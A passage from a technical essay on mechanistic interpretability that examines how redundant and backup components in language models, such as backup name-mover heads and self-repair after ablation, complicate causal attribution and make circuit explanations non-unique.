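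To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. In the layers involved, they ablated all other MLP neurons except four that are important on a large share of all prompts. They measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction, where 0 means no change.

| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
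| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Keeping only two of these neurons, the ones in layers 5 and 12, holds the divergence to about 0.2. The neuron in layer 14 keeps it below 0.5 with four of its five possible partners, so there are pairs with no neuron in common that each preserve most of the prediction. Here the separate subsets are each enough to produce the behavior itself, but a researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Chen and colleagues found an earlier sign of this pattern in GPT-2 small, where removing one of two OR connections changed almost nothing.

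The table describes the group when most other neurons in its layers are already ablated, so it doesn't show exactly how much each neuron matters in the intact model. The neurons are also in different layers, so a later one may respond to the loss of an earlier one, which would make it partly a backup.

The choice of measure also matters. If the six neurons together raise the scores of vowel-initial words far more than necessary, losing one could lower those scores noticeably but leave the probabilities almost unchanged. The neurons' effects could then be additive in the raw scores but redundant in the probabilities. This would be Mueller's ceiling effect, occurring in the final step, which converts scores to probabilities.

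Redundancy of this kind isn't universal. In a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Do degrees of causation help?

Graded measures might detect redundancy that yes-or-no tests of single components miss. Statisticians, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several such measures, which we can compute for component A in the OR and AND networks.

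The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the candidate cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the candidate would have produced the outcome, given that neither in fact occurred. With Y for the network's output, the definitions that Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give become

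- PN = P(Y would be 0 if A were 0, given A = 1 and Y = 1)
- PS = P(Y would be 1 if A were 1, given A = 0 and Y = 0)

PN suits a court deciding whether exposure to a chemical caused someone's illness. PS suits an official who wants to know how dangerous the chemical would be to healthy, unexposed people. Both are hard to estimate for people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. In a network, researchers can run the same input with and without the component they are testing.

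For our networks, PN concerns the input X = 1, where A, B and the output are all 1. Setting A to 0 leaves the OR network's output at 1 but changes the AND network's to 0, so PN is 0 for OR and 1 for AND. PS concerns X = 0, the only input where A and the output are both 0. B is also 0 there, so setting A to 1 changes the OR network's output to 1 but leaves the AND network's at 0. PS is therefore 1 for OR and 0 for AND. PN and PS are the noising and denoising effects of A, expressed as probabilities.

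Tian and Pearl also define the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the outcome would occur with the candidate cause and not without it. They show that

PNS = P(A = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(A = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

If X is 1 half the time, PNS is 1/2 in both networks, so it doesn't distinguish them. If X is 1 on 90% of inputs, PNS is 0.1 for OR and 0.9 for AND, so it depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network.

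On the input X = 1, A's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1) from the previous section, is 1/2 in the OR network and 1 in the AND network. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) illustrate the measure with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each vote's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. They suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a responsibility of 1 has no substitute.

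The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that all components start out ablated and we restore them one by one in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment we restore it. For n components, with v(S) for the output when only the set S works, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

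where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. On the input X = 1, restoring A first raises the OR network's output from 0 to 1, while restoring it second adds nothing. In the AND network, restoring A first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 1. The average is 1/2 in both cases.

| Measure for A | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | 0 |
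| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### What a single number leaves out

With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects. The difference between those effects distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate, but averaging removes it. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule that the Shapley value divides the effect of every interaction equally among its members, whether they are redundant or need each other.

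The ambiguity grows with the number of components. Each component has a Shapley value of 1/10 whether the network contains ten duplicates, ten indispensable components, or ten components that each add a tenth of the output. A researcher could safely remove one component from the first network but not from the second, and couldn't learn this from the Shapley values. Responsibility distinguishes these two networks, since it is 1/10 for each duplicate and 1 for each indispensable component.

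But responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make a component decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes this using a case with three players, where the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} are each responsible for an outcome. All three players get a responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. A network with the output C OR (A AND B) has the same structure. When A, B and C are all on, each has a responsibility of 1/2, but C's Shapley value is 2/3 while A and B each have 1/6, because C can turn the output on alone and A and B can only do so together.

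Preemption is also a problem for these measures. In the backup network, where B switches on only if A fails, A's PN is 0, its PS is 1 and its Shapley value is 1/2, exactly as in the OR network. Its responsibility is 1 if we may hold B at 0 while A is off. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's. They note that Suzy's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 if we rule out as unreasonable the situation where Billy throws and misses. Responsibility then no longer distinguishes an idle backup from an active duplicate.

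Urbaniak and colleagues show that PN can even give a higher score to the wrong cause. In a version of their bank example with some randomness, the bank checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and 90% of the women who pass. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, her chance of a loan would have been 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If she had instead had good credit, it would have been 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. PN is therefore higher for her credit than for her gender, although the bank never saw her credit score.

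Another option is to report the interaction between two components alongside their individual scores. This interaction is −1 for OR and 1 for AND. But Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that scores for pairs can fail when three components interact. Their example is the XOR of three inputs. If any one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so no pair has an effect of its own. Some standard pair scores are zero in this case, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and produce pairwise interactions that don't exist.

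Aghilar and colleagues instead report three numbers for each component, based on how much it improves the result when added to different sets of others. Its unique contribution is the smallest improvement. Its redundancy is the improvement it makes alone minus the smallest, and its synergy is the largest minus the improvement it makes alone. In the OR network, A's improvement is 1 alone and 0 when B is working, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. In the AND network, its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1.

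They applied this to ten of the heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, testing all 1,024 subsets. When one name mover head was the only one of the ten working, it changed the logit difference by only −0.05. In its most favorable combination, it raised the logit difference by 0.53. Another name mover head's effect ranged from −1.21 to +0.19. The extremes are taken over 512 combinations, so a single unusual combination can determine them. Still, the results show that no single number describes what such a head contributes.

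### The cost of testing combinations

For all measures that take every combination of components into account, each additional component doubles the work, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve neurons require 4,096 runs per prompt, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10⁴³. Computing degrees of responsibility exactly is in general at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, even when every variable is binary.

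Testing only pairs takes much less computation. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which make about 103 million pairs. Testing pairs would have exposed the redundancy in Shilov and colleagues' group, since removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised the divergence tenfold. It would not expose three exact duplicates, because after any two are removed, the third is enough to preserve the output.

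Shapley values that use only pairs have a similar weakness. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads for pruning by adding each head's individual effect to half of its interaction with every other head, ignoring larger groups. According to the paper, this is adequate when interactions among three or more heads are weak or mostly redundant. Three duplicates are a counterexample. Each has an individual effect of 1 and an interaction of −1 with each of the other two, so its approximate score is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, but its exact Shapley value is 1/3. Pruning every component that scores 0 would remove all three and lose the behavior.

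Random sampling makes larger problems feasible but introduces some errors. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues with an hour of computing time on inexpensive hardware, an exact search for actual causes timed out at 17 variables, while their sampling method gave the correct attribution 85% of the time with 89 variables.

Researchers can also use other evidence to decide which combinations to test. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by estimated importance on ten million prompts and linked neurons that appeared together in the top five unusually often. They then ablated only the resulting groups. Because they took the top five in each layer instead of setting a minimum effect, a neuron with a small individual effect could still qualify. For 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group of at most 128 neurons that was necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one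 layer.

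## What if a backup takes over only after damage?

In the backup network used earlier to compare theories of actual causation, component B stays off while A works and switches on when A fails. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small while checking whether their indirect-object circuit was missing anything. They knocked out all the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the strongest direct influence on the output "backup name movers".

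In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favor the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to tolerate damage.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by substituting activations from other prompts. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the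 score of the model's favored answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss.

### Direct and total effects

To detect compensation, McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a component's importance:

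- The total effect is the change in the output when researchers change the component and let everything after it recompute. Ordinary ablation measures this.
- The direct effect is the change in the output when they change the component and hold all other components at the values they had in the original run.

McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, an ablation's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because the ablation can also disrupt later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair. In the backup network, ablating A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0.

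The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause also holds some variables at their actual values. Measuring a total effect holds nothing else fixed, and measuring a direct effect holds everything else fixed. The definition allows either extreme or anything in between, so a component is a cause if its direct effect is large enough to change the outcome, even if its total effect is zero. A component with no direct effect can still be a cause, such as the heads that steer attention away from "John", which affect the answer through the name movers.

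Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran an experiment that includes some of these intermediate choices. In six Pythia models, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 from the logit difference. They then froze selected backup heads at their original outputs, either alone or together with the copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have raised. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in four of the models. A negative number means it rose.

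| Model | Nothing frozen (total effect) | Backup heads frozen | Backup and suppression heads frozen | Everything frozen (direct effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

In the smallest model, the retrieval heads appear to contribute nothing under ordinary ablation, but freezing the backup and suppression heads reveals almost all of the retrieval heads' contribution. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss with both groups frozen is twice what the retrieval heads had contributed, because components after the frozen ones still recomputed and added to the loss. Freezing a few components therefore doesn't always give a result between the total and direct effects.

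### How common and how complete is self-repair?

The early evidence came from narrow tasks or from removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated attention heads one at a time on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. Models of several sizes and families partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

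The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the network sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head improved the prediction in those cases. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30%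 of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They also found that replacing the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with zeros, where only normalization could compensate, sometimes raised the right token's score.

A second source of apparent repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, although no component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of this effect, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

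Rushing and Nanda also hypothesize that real backups might arise because several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. These heads are therefore backups for the Mary-and-John task but can be working parts elsewhere. The hypothesis doesn't seem to apply to every head, since Rushing and Nanda's impression is that the network doesn't compensate for the loss of induction heads.

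### Were the backups idle?

If much of self-repair is anti-erasure, many of the parts that seem to take over were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer.

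Instead of simply deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of their true-or-false signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at λ = 0 it is absent, and at λ = −1 it is reversed. At each setting, they measured how much each of 81 later units supported the verdict. If a unit switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay level until the signal becomes weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead describe the contributions with a straight line,

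contribution = b + gλ,

where b and g are constants for each unit. For 68 of the 81 units, the slope g was reliably different from zero, and for 52 it was negative, meaning that the unit supported the verdict more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

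Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such units are counterweights, which already pull against the core in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases them. But an idle backup can also have a negative slope. In the backup network with X = 1, B equals 1 − A, which is a straight line with a negative slope, even though B contributes nothing while A works. Counterweights and idle backups differ in their contribution at λ = 1, b + g, which is negative for a counterweight and zero for an idle backup. Ahmad and colleagues found that some of the later units opposed the verdict in the intact model and others were inert. Their results are therefore good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that every backup was already active.

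Their scale also shows that an ablation can reverse or amplify a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting it to 0 on a true statement gives λ = −2, a reversed signal of twice the normal strength. Setting it to 0 on a false statement gives λ = 2, which doubles the normal signal. Such differences between prompts could account for some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

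Components often counteract each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer sometimes added a contribution in the same direction as the missing one. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the reversal. GPT-2 also doesn't show the reversal, so it can't explain the backup name movers there.

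The amount of suppression may also determine how well a model withstands damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads that contributed 0.5 to the logit difference, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, more than it had lost. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. Before any removal, copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model has more suppression to release. Attention heads outside the suppression group also restored less on balance in the large model. These results come from one task, although Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend in a second model family.

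### What ordinary ablation finds

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to lossy OR gates, which suggests overdetermination instead.

Mueller also says that simple ablation would find the preempting part but not the backup, which appears only after researchers ablate the preempting part. But simple ablation finds the preempting part only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the backup network, compensation is complete, so single ablations miss both A and B.

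Ordinary ablation shows that the retrieval heads matter in Pythia-12B, but in Pythia-410M it slightly raises the logit difference, so a search would overlook these heads or classify them as harmful. Wang and colleagues found the name movers in GPT-2 small by changing only what each head sends directly to the output, not through other heads, which prevented the backups from responding. Removing all the name movers together by ordinary ablation would have lowered the logit difference by only about 0.18 out of 3.56.

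Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits. They argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large reduction in their measured effect seldom hides them. A search is more likely to miss components near the threshold, or those whose loss a backup fully compensates for.

Mueller is right that single ablations miss a backup that does nothing until another component is damaged. But if the supposed backup normally lowers the right answer's score, ablating it alone raises that score, so researchers can find it. They would probably label it a suppressor without suspecting that it could compensate for another component.

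Researchers can look for idle backups by removing the main part and searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways to find backups on the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Each method ranks the heads, and its score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating single heads in the intact model scored 0.603. The paper's own method, which uses the change from the intact model to one without the name movers, scored 0.941, but it requires researchers to specify the main heads.

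### Does an idle backup belong in the explanation?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether an output should be attributed to the attention layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate when researchers ablate that layer. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation may help. For a particular output of the intact network, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the main component as a cause but not the idle backup.

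The main argument for leaving the backup out is that an account of how the network produced an output shouldn't include a component that did nothing. Including every part that might help after some kind of damage could also make the explanation very large. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a model in normal use never undergoes this sort of ablation, so the backup's ability to compensate for it may never matter.

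But without the backup we can't explain why the behavior survives damage. Some damage does occur in practice, since engineers often compress models by storing their weights less precisely. When Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Someone whose explanation covered only the retrieval heads would have predicted about three times the actual drop. An explanation that included the compensating parts could also show why the same prediction might be more accurate for a larger model.

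An idle backup therefore belongs in an explanation of how reliably the network performs a task, but not in an explanation of a single output. Counterweights belong in both, because they affect the output even when nothing is damaged.

Whether an explanation should include backups also depends on which inputs it covers. The backup name movers sometimes copy names in general text, so an account of how GPT-2 small copies names would have to include them even if it described only the undamaged model.

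### A search that found no backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looked for a backup after finding that ablating 20 connections almost eliminated the models' preference for living or lifeless nouns. For each of the four models, it deleted the whole sufficient circuit from the graph and reran the search algorithm on the rest. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004, where 1 would match the full model. When it deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuits reached 0.016 to 0.056.

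The paper takes this as further evidence that the original connections are necessary, but acknowledges that a different search objective, other data or a much larger set of connections might still reveal a backup.

The second search adds little to the earlier ablation. Ablating the 20 connections while leaving the rest of the network free to respond had already reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. If a backup had taken over, the behavior would have survived that ablation.

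The kind of ablation also limits the conclusion. The next word is likely to name a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". The study replaced activations from the first kind of prompt with ones from the second, so the ablated connections carried the wrong information instead of none. A backup would have had to outweigh this false signal, and one that works only when information is missing could have gone undetected. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the ablation resembles λ = −1, whereas replacing activations with neutral averages would be closer to λ = 0.

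A backup may also share earlier steps with the main circuit. One of the most important connections in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP, which appears to prepare information about the verb for later components. If a backup in a late layer depends on the same information, cutting this connection disables the backup too. Similarly, we wouldn't expect the backup name movers in GPT-2 small to produce the right name if researchers also removed the heads that detect the repeated name. The animacy result is therefore better evidence against a second complete route through the network than against backups for individual steps.

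### Tests that activate an unused part

Ablation can hide parts a network uses, but it can also make an unused part look important. Suppose we propose {B} as the circuit in the backup network and test whether it is sufficient when X = 1. We ablate A, the only part outside the circuit. This switches B on and the output stays at 1, so {B} passes with perfect faithfulness even though B did nothing in the original run. The test shows only that B can produce the output. We can tell that B didn't produce the original output by comparing its activation in the two runs, which is 0 in the original and 1 in the test.

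A similar problem can arise when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. An activation is usually a list of numbers, and some methods copy only one weighted combination of them, called a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a component has two numbers, p and q. The number p is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered prompt, but no later component uses it. A later component adds 2q to the output, but q is 0 on both prompts, so the component doesn't affect the output on either prompt.

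Suppose we run the altered prompt and copy in only the average of p and q, leaving their difference unchanged. The average is ½ in the original run and 0 in the altered run, so the patch raises both p and q by ½. Since q is now ½, the output rises by 1. If the original prompt's output was 1 higher, the patch has restored it, and the direction looks sufficient. But copying the whole component would set p to 1 and leave q at 0, so the output would not change.

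Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a published reply, and in 2026 Ahmad and colleagues still described it as contested. The example depends on q being 0 whenever the network runs normally. If q takes other values on other ordinary prompts, the pathway isn't dormant in general, and the patch would have revealed something the network does on those prompts but not on these two.

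## Which circuit is the explanation when many pass the same tests?

In the OR network, where A and B both copy the input X, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that faithfulness and minimality aren't enough to single out one of these circuits, but that a richer set of tests is.

### The proof for two pathways

The proof treats each circuit as a simplified model of the network, in which every component outside the circuit stays at 0. Let p be the probability that X = 1. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong with probability p. The other three circuits are never wrong, so faithfulness rules out only the empty one.

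Minimality then rules out {A, B}, because either member can be removed. This leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and a preference for simpler or more elegant circuits can't break it. If we swap A and B, the network stays the same, so any reason for choosing {A} is an equally good reason for choosing {B}.

In the proof, we go back to all three faithful circuits and add interventions on single components to get a unique answer. We set A or B to 0 or 1 in the network and compare the output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that leaves out a component predicts that setting that component does not change the output.

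| Intervention | Network's output | Prediction of {A} | Prediction of {B} | Prediction of {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X (wrong if X = 0) | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 (wrong if X = 1) | X | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X (wrong if X = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 (wrong if X = 1) | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. It is also the only one of the three that is complete in the original sense.

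Minimality is safe to use only as the last test, on circuits that have passed all the others. A researcher who discards {A, B} at the start for being too large has no correct candidate left once the interventions begin.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of surviving circuits, because a circuit must make correct predictions for every intervention to survive. Researchers therefore can't make an explanation unique by testing fewer interventions.

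This argument depends on some circuit being exactly right. In practice, researchers usually keep the circuit with the lowest average error, and adding interventions can change which circuit that is. Suppose one circuit has an error of 1% and another has an error of 2%. If their errors on the added interventions are 20% and 3%, the second circuit may now have the lower average and be selected, although it was rejected before.

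In the OR network, we also know which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding such interventions in larger networks as an open problem.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ties are in trained networks, using networks small enough to list every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes the XOR of two inputs. They ran each possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

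They then tried to work out what each of these circuits computes. Working forward from the inputs, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for where the network might run it. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". To test a proposed match, they used an interchange intervention, in which they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from a run on another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for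 each.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

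These counts overstate the number of competing explanations. A list of all faithful circuits can include circuits that contain others on the list, as {A, B} contains {A}. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which puts few constraints on how a neuron can be interpreted. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity.

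Preferring simple or sparse explanations still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than a completely different one. The problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Different circuits in Pythia and GPT-2

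Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search repeatedly and compare the results. Two 2026 studies did this and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also do different things. In their copying task, a model reads a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They kept all other settings the same within each model.

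Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest, Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches of the same band.

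If the circuits were specialized, connections found for only one band should help mainly on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues added such connections to the core that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the circuits' full accuracy.

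They also checked that their method could detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. In those six, the circuits for copying and recall overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections found for one gave no benefit on the other.

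The interchangeable circuits in Pythia are probably more like {A, D} and {B, D} in the earlier network, where D is indispensable and A and B are alternatives, than like the separate routes {A} and {B} in the OR network. Removing {A} from the OR network leaves B to produce the output, but removing any one of the 75 circuits in Pythia brought accuracy down to 0.44% or less.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, started from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. If a provider submits a circuit as part of that documentation, a second competent analyst should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale therefore searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random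 seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior arises and how many components are involved. The statements differed for 73.2% of circuit pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was only 0.04.

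Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits got right. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, since interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
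|---|---|---|
| Networks | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a sequence | Mary-and-John task |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Seven choices of method |
| Search | ACDC | Gradient-based estimates |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Overlap | Average of 0.37 to 0.80 | Median of 0.04 |
| Evidence about function | Accuracy on other word bands | Agreement on single prompts |

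The most important difference is that Mahale's circuits didn't all pass the same test. A circuit had to reach a threshold on one of four metrics. Over half qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, and only 877 on sufficiency. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections. Removing ten connections can break a behavior that those ten can't produce alone. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is close to chance if being right means scoring the correct name above the wrong one. By contrast, in the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band.

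The search method may add to the difference. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests on Pythia-1.4B, circuits found by a gradient-based method were right on 2% of prompts, compared with 88% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

Size also affects the overlap scores. A ten-connection circuit that lies entirely inside one with 10,000 connections has an overlap of 0.001. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs instead of 73%. For random circuits of equal size, they differed for 42% of pairs, so chance alone does not explain the agreement between circuits found by search.

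But differences in size and tests can't explain everything, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where the circuits were right on about 95% of prompts. If the measurement is sound, even accurate circuits fail on different prompts. It is sound only if Mahale scored all circuits on the same prompts. Mahale doesn't specify this, and the random seeds in the paper select different samples.

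The Pythia results are compatible with this pattern. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. The circuits are interchangeable in that they are about equally accurate on every band, but the agreement figures don't show that they make the same mistakes.

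The studies therefore don't contradict each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can differ in structure without being specialized for different inputs. Mahale shows that an analyst choosing among published methods can get very different circuits, some of which barely perform the task. A direct test would apply one standard of sufficiency to all of Mahale's circuits, then compare how well those that pass do on new prompts. Both studies already give a reason not to treat the result of a single search as *the* circuit for a task.

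### Reporting the whole family

If several minimal circuits pass, one response is to report all of them. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if the processor and one particular disk fail. The smallest sufficient set of faults is the power supply alone, but someone who wants to prevent outages needs to know all three sets.

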